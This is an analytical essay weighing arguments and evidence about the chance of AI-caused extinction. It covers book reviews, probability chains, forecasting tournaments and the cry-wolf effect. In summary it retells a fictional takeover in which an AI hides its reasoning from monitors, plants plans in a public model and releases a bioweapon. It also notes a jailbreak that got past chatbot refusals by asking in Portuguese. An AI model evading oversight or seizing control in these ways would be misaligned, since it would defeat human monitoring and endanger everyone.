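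Some reviewers criticised the book's writing. Transformer ran its *Book Review* under a headline saying the book should be a wake-up call but was "such a chore to read". The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* set such matters aside, reasoning that if a book claims we are all about to die, the only question that matters is whether it is right.

The more damaging reviews came from people who think the danger is serious. One of these reviews, Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), concentrated on the fourth step. Collier pointed out that humanity gets only one try if today's systems are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing useful. That would be plausible if AI jumped suddenly from below human ability to far above it, which is called a fast takeoff. If AI improves gradually, even if quickly, engineers can make mistakes on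 weaker systems and learn from them. She found only two sentences about fast takeoff in the introduction, and no defence of it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier didn't believe him.

Collier also argued that the book uses evidence selectively. It cites the way engineers grow today's AI as a reason to expect alien goals, but Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand. Collier grants the reply that the danger comes from superintelligence itself, not from any particular technology. In that case, though, facts about current technology can't add much to anyone's confidence. The book also describes "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that sent a journalist jealous, angry messages, but leaves out that companies have since made such behaviour very rare.

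*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the "it" in the book's title means an AI able to take over the world. A weaker AI that tries and fails might teach us something, but nobody would yet have experience with one strong enough to succeed. In the comments, Collier admitted that she had used the most extreme name for a sudden jump when a milder one would have done, but she didn't accept the definition. She argued that taking over the world requires more than intelligence. The biologists she had asked doubted that an AI could engineer the organisms it would need without many slow experiments in real laboratories. She argued that there could be a wide range of capability in which AI beats human experts but still can't overpower everyone, and that what people do while AI is in that range would matter.

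Collier's main objection was that the book's arguments showed only that everyone *might* die, when it was meant to show that everyone *will*. She would have agreed with a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die". A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* defended the book by citing its examples of failed safeguards. In one, companies had trained chatbots to refuse requests in English for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get round the training by asking in Portuguese. Collier replied that other safeguards had worked. The Portuguese example is a good reason to expect trouble with more capable systems, but a mixed record can't justify putting the risk at 95 per cent.

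The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, raised a similar objection. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he put the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent and recommended "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who wrote the reply, had argued that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent confident that every hopeful assumption holds, and that racing to build superintelligence therefore carries a double-digit chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that a 10 per cent chance of ruin was neither the book's thesis nor what he had been arguing against.

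MIRI's defenders have a better reply to the charge that they think current research is irrelevant, which is that they think it is *insufficient*. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure of that, when future researchers will have help from much better AI and may be able to gain extra time. The post *I enjoyed most of IABIED* praises the book's basic case but rejects its conclusion on similar grounds, because the years before superintelligence should bring many chances to reduce the risk.

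On the evidence in these exchanges, the reviewers are right about the title. Yudkowsky's record also counts against him. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial prophet of doom can be overconfident and still be right. Collier and MacAskill also leave much of the argument intact. Even at a probability of 10 per cent, the decision rule in the previous section could justify very expensive precautions. The lower figure matters more when choosing among precautions, because a decades-long ban looks most attractive to someone sure that nothing milder can work.

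### What a detailed story adds

The book's middle chapters tell the story of an AI named Sable, which a company called Galvanic leaves to think for sixteen hours overnight. A new technique makes Sable smarter when it runs on more chips. Sable reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English, and as its thoughts turn into something like a new language, the alarms meant to detect forbidden ideas stop going off. It slips its plans into the weaker AI that Galvanic sells to the public. Copies of that AI steal cryptocurrency, rent computers, and release an infection that feels like a slight cold but a month later gives each victim an average of twelve different cancers. Humanity gives Sable enormous computing power to find cures, and eventually Sable no longer needs humanity.

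Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, because every detail has to come true, but it can make the story *seem* more probable. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people to estimate the chance of a flood in North America that would drown more than a thousand people. They asked others about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

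Sable may have had the opposite effect on sceptical readers. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander complained that each dramatic twist gives readers another chance to decide that it all sounds crazy. He preferred the approach of AI 2027, a scenario he had helped to write, in which companies gradually hand over the economy because it makes business sense. A dull story is probably more persuasive, but it isn't more likely to come true for that reason, and readers may scrutinise it less when everything sounds normal.

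Alexander's more serious objection was to the new technique, which he called an unjustified assumption. It turns a gradual story, in which many competing AIs improve over several years, into one where a single AI becomes dangerous overnight. He wrote that if the authors think such a breakthrough is likely, they should argue for it, because it is where they disagree with more moderate people. The commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* thought this kind of criticism exaggerated the jump. Real AI companies have combined several breakthroughs in a single training run, and the commenter rated the story as a bit stranger than average given current trends, but not magical.

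A story like this is useful to someone who can't imagine how a computer program could hurt anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can know the details in advance. One coherent example is enough to show that such harm is possible, but it can't show that the harm will happen.

### Carlsmith's multiplication

Carlsmith estimated the probability that each of his six premises would be true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were, and multiplied the results. Only the three middle estimates are higher in the right-hand column.

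| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate (2021) | Higher middle estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 40% | 60% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 80% |
| 5. The power-seeking disempowers practically everyone | 40% | 60% |
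| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | about 14% |

None of the three changes is larger than 20 percentage points, and someone could make all of them after one good conversation, but together they nearly triple the overall probability. Carlsmith knew his estimates were rough, and in 2022 he added a note saying his overall figure had risen above 10 per cent.

The total of 5 per cent isn't directly comparable with MIRI's 95 per cent or more, because it includes the chance that nobody builds such systems. If we take the first two premises as given, Carlsmith's other four estimates multiply to about 10 per cent, and the higher estimates to about 27 per cent. To reach 95 per cent on those four steps, a person would need to be almost 99 per cent sure of each one. That much confidence is hard to justify for the fifth premise, which depends on how governments,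 companies and armies react to an emergency nobody has seen.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also make a risk look too small. Yudkowsky has called this the multiple-stage fallacy. In his best example, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Giving him a 50 per cent chance at each produced a total of about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen. But the method was flawed because a candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than people thought, so his chances at the fifth should go up.

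Suppose a disaster requires two steps, and we are equally likely to live in a safe world, where each step has a 10 per cent chance, or a dangerous one, where each has a 90 per cent chance. The chance of both steps happening is 1 per cent in the safe world and 81 per cent in the dangerous one, which averages to 41 per cent. Each step has a 50 per cent chance overall, but multiplying 50 per cent by 50 per cent gives only 25 per cent. The second step should instead be given an 82 per cent chance, because once the first has happened we are probably in the dangerous world. Similarly, someone estimating Carlsmith's fifth premise has to assume that misaligned AI has already done about a trillion dollars of damage, and set aside how unlikely that seemed beforehand.

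People are also reluctant to say "99 per cent" about anything. If they give 90 per cent to each of ten nearly certain steps, the combined probability falls to 35 per cent. And a chain describes only one route to disaster, so the probabilities of any others have to be added.

Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of conditions can also make survival look unlikely. Someone can list six things that must all go well for humanity to survive, give each a 65 per cent chance, and conclude that we have less than an 8 per cent chance. Pinker's complaint about "one dubious assumption after another" is therefore fair only if survival doesn't also depend on a series of assumptions. The best protection is to try both lists and see whether the answers agree.

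Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review calls the objection from chained assumptions reasonable. The objection is that smarter-than-human AI may take decades to build, further decades to spread through the economy, and still longer to become more powerful than people. The danger might then be a century away, and by that time we may know how to deal with it. Alexander replies that it is hard to get the chance of the full nightmare within the next decade below 5 to 10 per cent. This seems too strong. Carlsmith's original estimates gave about 5 per cent over five decades, and he wasn't trying to dismiss the risk.

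### Can anyone put a number on it?

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, Prospect reported. Others at the AI companies offered their own figures. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, the columnist at Talking Points Memo found the exercise absurd. He compared it to a late-night dormitory argument in which one person announces that he is an "under 10%" man and another boasts of more than 50. He thinks these people have no framework for assigning such probabilities. He also endorsed a point from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, that most insiders know very little about the fields, such as biology, from which they expect extinction to come.

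Marcus himself was less dismissive. He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found the account of the companies' thinking disconcerting and plausible.

The usual defence of p(doom) is that a probability can describe a degree of belief as well as a frequency. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency, but engineers also had to judge the risk of the first moon landing without past cases. A person who refuses to give a number and then opposes every precaution is acting as though the probability were low.

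That defence justifies having an estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate reliable. Testing a forecaster takes a long series of forecasts, and nobody can build up such a record on human extinction, so "27 per cent" is little more informative than "about a quarter".

Words can mislead even more than numbers do. In his short review of the book, MacAskill called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important" but gave no number, which would have prevented much of the discussion that followed. Bensinger took him for someone who wasn't very worried. In the exchange published under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, asked Bensinger about the phrase. Bensinger replied that it might have been a polite way of saying 1 in 10,000. Shlegeris thought MacAskill's real figure was perhaps 5 per cent, or 500 times higher.

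Putting a number on p(doom) still leaves the term ambiguous. MacAskill gave a range of 1 to 40 per cent in that discussion and 1 to 10 per cent on a podcast, and said the figure depends on what exactly one means.

### The forecasting tournament

If individual guesses are unreliable, we could ask people with good forecasting records for estimates and have them debate the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other risks. They gave private estimates, discussed them in teams, and then could revise them.

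| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely changed either group's estimates. The organisers couldn't reward accuracy about 2100, so for distant questions they paid people partly for predicting the other participants' answers. The superforecasters could reasonably suspect that people choose to study AI risk because they already fear it, and the experts could reasonably doubt that a talent for predicting elections helps much with a technology that has no precedent.

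The institute looked for the cause in a second project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read each other's arguments and talked at length. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Each side could describe the other's view, so misunderstanding didn't explain the gap, and they largely agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. The gap came mostly from different starting assumptions, which meant the two groups could read the same paper and reasonably disagree about who had to prove what. Sceptics thought that such an extraordinary claim needed very strong evidence, and that the world usually changes more slowly than theories predict. The worried group thought that a species which creates something smarter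 than itself should expect trouble unless someone shows otherwise.

One of the tournament's short-term questions, now settled, was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that it would happen by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. It happened in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the technology, the superforecasters by more. That should lower our confidence in their 0.38 per cent estimate, to the extent that it assumed slow progress. But fast progress supports only Carlsmith's first premise, and the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about extinction.

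Broader surveys give results closer to the experts' numbers, though individual answers vary widely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5 per cent. The median rose to 10 per cent for a question about people's inability to control advanced AI. This looks like another case of the conjunction fallacy, because that question describes a narrower set of events, which should if anything be less likely. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

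Many of those respondents may never have studied the arguments. Severin Field, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked 111 AI professionals about the field's basic ideas, and only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The surveys are poor evidence for any particular figure, though they are good evidence that worry about extinction isn't confined to an eccentric minority of AI researchers.

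### Pinker and Alexander, autumn 2026

The dispute over confidence became personal in September 2026. On 20 September, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that formal debates are a spectator sport that rewards clever insults and reduces a complicated issue to two sides. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but stood by his view that most of the "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including our bodies, into paperclips.

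Much of the quarrel was about manners. Alexander had accused Pinker of making or promoting claims that people fear AI only because they are men, that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy, and that others should laugh them out of the room. Pinker replied that an attack on an idea isn't an attack on a person. He is right, but the remarks Alexander listed are about people. Whether or not Pinker promoted them, they have no bearing on any of the six premises. Alexander was no gentler in his answering letter, where he called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels.

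Pinker argued that people who expect superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity that can be extended from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally an all-knowing machine. He wrote that in reality any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This substantive objection disputes the first premise, and the point about experiments also bears on the fifth.

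Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever we decide the word means, and reminded Pinker of their earlier arguments. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an account of a 2022 email discussion, Pinker and Marcus were then more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Alexander and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson were more impressed by its abilities. In one blunder, GPT-3 failed to work out that adding a trophy to two on a table makes three, which GPT-4 could do. In 2023 Pinker pointed to new failures and doubted that progress would be exponential. Later models continued to improve.

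Alexander also cited research showing that rats, primates and other animals that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI models show the same pattern. He pointed to a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. For anyone who still objected to the concept of intelligence, he recalled a 2017 spoof paper arguing that no machine could ever be "larger" than a human, since some people are tall and thin and others short and fat. The same reasoning would imply that a cruise ship is not larger than a person.

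This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing, and the record of failed predictions is embarrassing for Pinker. It is a weaker answer to his point about experiments. A machine could beat us at every mental test and still have to wait three weeks for cells to grow in a dish, which is close to what the biologists told Collier. The general factor doesn't settle how much waiting would slow a superintelligence down, which is still an open question.

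Pinker's other main objection is that scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He made it in the open letter, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. In 2022 he had mocked the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". The objection targets the fourth premise, and Carlsmith had already answered it with instrumental convergence. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* were surprised that Pinker still seemed not to know this reply after years of debate.

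Pinker has a stronger case when he doubts that a real system would pursue one goal so single-mindedly. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and they need not behave like the machine in the thought experiment. Whether training produces such a relentless planner is an empirical question, as Carlsmith admitted. Pinker's objection would lower the estimate for the fourth premise, but bringing that estimate close to zero would require evidence about how trained systems behave.

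Pinker also made concessions. IT之家 reports that he admitted underestimating how capable language models would become, and that he hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He found it ironic that many people driving the race came from the group that had been warning about it. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. By worrying about poorly restrained agents, he accepts a mild version of the fourth premise. Alexander, who in June had put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent, wanted better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Their policies differ mainly on the slowdown.

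Pinker thinks that talk of doom is counterproductive and doesn't help with the dangers he recognises. This is a criticism of tone and its effects, not of any premise. MacAskill, who takes the risk of AI takeover much more seriously, tells a story that supports Pinker's claim. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he described trying to interest a donor who could have doubled philanthropic funding for AI safety. The donor was worried about AI takeover, but thought that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered this a dumb idea and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's article in Time was largely to blame. The story involves only one donor, and the cause is uncertain. MacAskill added that such effects don't justify misleading people about what one believes.

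On 23 November Pinker followed up with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with the darker of the two endings of AI 2027, in which an AI spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Alexander had written that he would like to read Pinker's words back to him and ask "Really? Really?" after every sentence, and Pinker used the phrase as the heading for this passage.

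The quotation makes the ending look silly, which is a fair criticism of the story. But it doesn't undermine Alexander's probability, because the chance that AI kills everyone is the sum over all the ways it could happen, and this exact sequence could contribute almost nothing. To bring the total down, Pinker would have to show that the other routes fail too, most plausibly because they all rely on the same weak premise.

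Pinker also criticized Alexander's estimate of the risk. He wrote that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, which would make it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The two figures come from separate posts, the higher from 2023 and the lower from June 2026, so they reflect Alexander becoming less worried rather than a range he holds today. Pinker took Rubio's odds from a betting market, where people lose money if they are wrong, but no market can do the same for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet.

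## Past apocalypses and false alarms

Many critics look at how earlier predictions of doom turned out, because a betting market can't settle whether AI will cause extinction. In The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026), a columnist writes that every new technology from the printing press to television caused a panic among the elite, and that Al Gore expected the Arctic's summer ice to be gone by 2014. The columnist takes this as a reason to doubt people who now predict AI catastrophe.

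One objection to warnings of AI catastrophe is inductive, holding that earlier predictions of doom failed, so this one probably will too. Another is that each false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next warning, even if it is true. The two are easy to confuse because both start from the same list of failed predictions. But the first is about whether AI is dangerous, while the second is about whether people will listen to warnings, which matters most if AI is dangerous. The villagers in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf lost their sheep because they reasoned inductively from his false alarms that his last warning was false too.

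### A century of predicted endings

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor's 2026 history in Palladium, makes the inductive argument more carefully than most. He finds no popular fear before the First World War that technology would end civilisation. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After the war the fear became widespread. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that air power would do more than any other force to destroy it. Later generations feared nuclear blasts, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

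Landau-Taylor describes a common pattern. Intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning at this stage is usually sound. Some of them then argue, on looser assumptions, that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and drop the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the apocalypse, then loses interest without anyone announcing that it won't happen. He thinks the fear of AI fits this pattern, but says each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits.

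*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, is one of the best-known failed predictions of catastrophe. Ehrlich declared at the start of the book that the battle to feed humanity was over, and that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" despite any emergency programmes. He was especially gloomy about India. Famines did kill people in that decade, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia among other places, but most estimates put the total at a few million. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests quickly, and India's wheat crop grew by more than half between 1965 and 1970. The world's population has grown from about 3.5 billion when the book came out to more than 8 billion now.

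Ehrlich can't use Hans Jonas's defence that a prophecy of doom may prevent the doom, because he had said that no rescue would work. He gave a decade and a rough number of deaths, and he was wrong about both. In 2009 he and his wife Anne, who had worked on *The Population Bomb* with him, regretted its fictional scenarios, which critics had treated as predictions. But they also wrote that the book had been much too optimistic about the future. If Ehrlich could say that after the famines he predicted didn't happen, it is hard to know what would have changed his mind.

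Ehrlich's failed predictions show that a qualified scientist can be confident, popular and badly wrong about a catastrophe. They are a good reason to check whether a confident scientist has evidence, but they have no bearing on how AI systems behave.

### Choosing the comparisons

In a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attacked a cruder version of the inductive argument. Someone had posted an online thread arguing that fears about AI were as silly as people's past fears of coffee. Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and said he couldn't see how it differed from arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because a foolish person once wrongly thought halibut weren't fish.

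Alexander then noticed that his own side argues in much the same way. Stuart Russell, for example, often cites Rutherford's mistaken dismissal of atomic energy. An unfriendly reader could summarise this as "one thing turned out to be possible, so superintelligence is possible". Alexander concluded that such stories can at most refute someone who claims complete certainty, which few people do.

A more charitable reading is that the coffee story is meant to remind people of many other panics that came to nothing. Alexander replies that there is an opposite list. People worried too little about tobacco and about lead in petrol, and both did enormous harm. To use the list of panics as a guide, a critic would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander thinks nobody has. How someone collected the examples also matters. One case drawn at random from every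 fear in history would be weak evidence, but a case that a critic went looking for is worth almost nothing, since everyone already knew that at least one such case existed. (Even coffee is a poor choice. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander says that they did.)

The halibut objection largely doesn't apply to Palladium's history, because Landau-Taylor defines a class of predictions and looks for a common cause. It is harder to decide which of those predictions failed. Baldwin correctly predicted that there would be another great war and that aircraft would destroy cities, but he was wrong that civilisation wouldn't survive. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed around 7 per cent of Europe's people, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Someone who correctly expected civilisation to survive would still have been wrong to ignore Baldwin's warning.

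Some of the environmental dangers were also real. Landau-Taylor treats smog, acid rain and ozone-damaging chemicals as problems that industry proved able to solve. But he also says that most wealthy countries required cleaner technology during the 1970s, so the solutions depended on governments taking the danger seriously. These cases therefore give little support for ignoring warnings, though they are evidence against despair. The outcome of the nuclear cases is also unsettled, since the weapons still exist.

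Suppose we ignore all this and count every case as a failure. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its record alone. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Landau-Taylor's list contains roughly eight popular apocalypses: air war, nuclear blast, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and warming. With no successes in eight trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10 per cent chance that the ninth is real. If a critic adds coffee, television and enough other scares to bring the total to 98, the chance for the next one falls to 1 per cent. The rule is crude, and it assumes that the cases are alike and that we know nothing else about the next one. But it shows that the estimate depends heavily on which scares are counted, and that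 even a long run of failures doesn't bring the probability close to zero.

### Ten warnings that came to nothing

A run of false alarms counts much more heavily against forecasters who gave high probabilities of disaster. Suppose a forecaster warns of ten independent dangers and gives each a 10 per cent chance of disaster. By her estimates, the chance that none leads to disaster is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, which is too likely an outcome to show that she was wrong. If another forecaster gives each danger a 90 per cent chance, the same outcome has a probability of one in ten billion.

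The last column of the table shows how much a listener should still believe each forecaster. It assumes the listener first thought it equally likely that the forecaster's figures were right and that there was no danger.

| Chance given in each warning | Probability that all ten pass | Belief in the forecaster afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 47% |
| 10% | 35% | 26% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |

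False alarms are a strong reason to doubt forecasters who said that disaster was coming, but only a weak reason to doubt those who said that it might come. Palladium's history complains that careful forecasters speak only of possibilities, so nobody can prove them wrong in public. That is true of a single warning, but a long record of false alarms can still count against them. If a forecaster gave 29 warnings at 10 per cent each and those estimates were accurate, the probability that no disaster would follow is below 5 per cent.

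The calculation also requires the warnings to be independent. If ten warnings all rest on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being true, all ten will be false alarms 90 per cent of the time, so they should count as closer to one warning than ten. Many warnings about AI share assumptions. A conditional warning can also fail only if its condition is met. Yudkowsky's old prediction about nanotechnology failed, but his prediction about superintelligence hasn't been tested because nobody has built one.

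Nobody could ever look back on a correct forecast of extinction, so any survivors will find that every past forecast failed. Imagine a thousand planets that each face ten separate 10 per cent risks of extinction. About 349 would survive, and people on each of them could truthfully say that all ten warnings were false alarms. People on a thousand perfectly safe planets could say the same about the same warnings. Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer from our own survival.

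This reply applies only to forecasts of extinction. If Ehrlich had been right, billions of people would have survived to see it. People can also observe smaller disasters that might come before a larger one, so a century without any accidents involving misaligned AI would be evidence of safety.

### What false alarms do to listeners

In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, a warning siren has sounded by mistake many times. One resident told Nautilus that if it went off again, she would probably feel panic but would wait and try to find out whether the danger was real. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it most closely in weather warnings. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, with no tornado in the area and period they cover.

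In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different rates of false alarms. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas typically differ) in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. The data are about casualties, so they can't show directly that people heard the warnings and ignored them.

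For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked 804 people in counties with recent tornado warnings how they had responded, surveying each within a month of the event. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or protect themselves in other ways, yet they didn't seem to know that their local warnings were unreliable. Almost 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result and said that parts of the causal explanation were missing.

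*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a later and larger study, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and did not find the effect. Respondents guessed on average that 39 per cent of local warnings were false, when the actual figure was about 87 per cent. The actual local rate didn't predict whether they had taken protective action, and people who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Respondents usually felt relief after a false alarm. Fifty-eight per cent said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, although 44 per cent also said they would be more critical of it. The study relies on people's own reports of their behaviour, which may be flattering.

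Surveys can't easily separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places, so some researchers have run experiments. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to manage a town's roads in winter. Each night they could pay $1,000 from a virtual budget to salt the roads, or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. By the decision rule set out earlier, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost is at least 20 per cent. A computer aid that follows this rule perfectly gives many false alarms. According to the press release *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt, or 64 per cent, were unnecessary.

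When the aid became more cautious still, 38 of 56 recommendations were false alarms, and people trusted it less, followed its advice less and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate. Making the aid slightly less cautious didn't help significantly, and a much less cautious aid also led to poor decisions, perhaps because it missed too many frosts. LeClerc and Joslyn found that telling people the probability of frost made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

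*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study in the journal Management Science, explains why this may happen. Its participants played a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. Flat recommendations to take an unusual precaution suffered more from the cry-wolf effect than stated probabilities did, because the recommendations sounded falsely certain. Forecasts that gave both had most of the advantages of each. An expert who says "there is a one in five chance, so act now" doesn't look wrong if nothing happens, as she would if she had only said "act now".

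*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an online experiment with a British sample. Participants were randomly given forecasts that were accurate, prone to false alarms or prone to missing disasters. Those who had experienced false alarms spent less on protection after a new warning, while those who had experienced missed disasters spent more, whether or not there was a warning. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the probability stated in the forecast.

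These studies suggest that the cry-wolf effect is real in some settings but weaker than the fable implies. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) reach a similar view in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings*, which discusses an evacuation of coastal homes in Wellington, New Zealand, after which the sea did little damage. In their view, people generally keep responding as long as they understand the basis for the warning, and a loss of trust in institutions is the greater concern. When another storm approached that April, one mayor refused to declare an emergency and suggested that such declarations were becoming "woke". Eaves et al. recommend that officials publish a review after each event, explaining what they knew at the time and why they acted.

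### A warning with no end date

These findings apply only partly to AI. A tornado warning lasts less than an hour, and by evening everyone knows whether the tornado came. A warning that superintelligence could kill everyone has no end date, so it never officially becomes a false alarm. Listeners can't learn from its failure as LeClerc and Joslyn's students learned from a night without frost. But they may lose interest even without a false alarm, as Palladium's history describes.

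Weather forecasters are also right often enough to win back trust, which nobody who warns of extinction can do. The nearest comparison in these studies comes from Lim and colleagues, about 30 per cent of whose respondents lived in counties where no tornado warning in five years had been followed by an observed tornado. They still found no sign that a worse local record made people less likely to act, but the people in those counties knew from the news that tornadoes exist and kill.

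Audiences may also treat separate forecasters as one. In the experiments, a single source gives all the warnings, but the Spectator columnist holds Gore's remark about ice against people who study machine learning. A researcher can't control what Gore says, but she can avoid naming a date by which AGI will arrive unless she is willing to lose trust when the date passes, and she can give a probability along with any call for action. The experiments support that advice fairly well, though their participants risked small sums of money rather than their lives.

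### How the AI warnings have done so far

Critics who accuse AI companies of raising false alarms often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model was weak by today's standards.

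OpenAI's warning was a false alarm as a forecast of what GPT-2 itself would do. It was also limited, since OpenAI didn't mention extinction, called the staged release an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong. The phrase "too dangerous to release" spread mainly through headlines. Machine-written spam did become common a few years later, with better models. The nine-month delay caused few problems, but there is no good evidence that it prevented anything, and sceptics still use it as an example.

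The warnings of 2023 are harder to judge. After the pause letter, companies built much stronger systems without a catastrophe. That doesn't refute the signatories, who set no date for one, but it does count against anyone who thought the next model after GPT-4 was likely to be fatal. Many people also expected AI fakes to overwhelm the elections of 2024. Meta reported that December that AI material had made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. Meta had an interest in a low figure, but a surge of fakes was not obvious elsewhere either.

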